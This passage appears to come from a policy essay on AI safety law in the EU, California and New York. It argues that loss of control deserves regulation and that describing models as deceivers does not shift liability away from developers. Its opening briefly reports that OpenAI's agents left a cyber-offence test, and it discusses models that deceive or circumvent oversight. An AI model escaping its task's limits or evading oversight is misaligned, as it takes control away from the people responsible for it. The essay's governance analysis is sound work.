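The July attack weakens the case for leaving out loss of control. OpenAI was measuring the concrete risk, cyber offence, when its agents left the test. A test of hacking ability doesn't show whether a model will stay within the limits of its task. Open developers have particular reason to check this before they publish a model's weights, because they can't recall the copies afterwards.

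### Whether describing the model as an actor blurs responsibility

Another objection, a legal one, is that using words like "deceives" or "evades control" for a model in law may lead people to treat the model as the wrongdoer and the company as its victim. The texts do sometimes compare models to people. The EU Code's list of harmful tendencies includes "lawlessness", explained as disregarding legal duties that would apply to "similarly situated persons". California's definition of catastrophic risk likewise compares a model's conduct to human crimes.

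However, these texts place every duty on the developer, and none of them penalises a model. All ten commitments in the EU Code's safety chapter state what "Signatories commit" to do, and the eighth requires companies to assign clear responsibility for managing risks at every level of the organisation. The state laws likewise penalise companies for failing to publish, report or follow their frameworks.

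Describing the model as a possible deceiver can even strengthen the case against a careless company. A guard dog's owner who has put up a sign saying that the dog bites can hardly claim to be surprised when it does. Similarly, a developer that has published a plan for models that circumvent oversight can hardly claim to be surprised when one does, even under New York's clause about another "person, entity, or factor".

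Industry groups in California did worry that SB 53 would leave accountability "muddled", though for a different reason. They wanted the bill to say that a developer isn't responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. Calling the model a tool wouldn't settle that dispute between companies.

The objection is stronger where a duty may depend on the model's intentions, as with California's "deceptive techniques" and the EU Code's "hostile" operations. The company must still comply, but it can use doubts about those intentions to narrow what it has to do. Lawmakers could prevent this by adopting a definition that doesn't depend on intent, like the one in the US government's voluntary practices.
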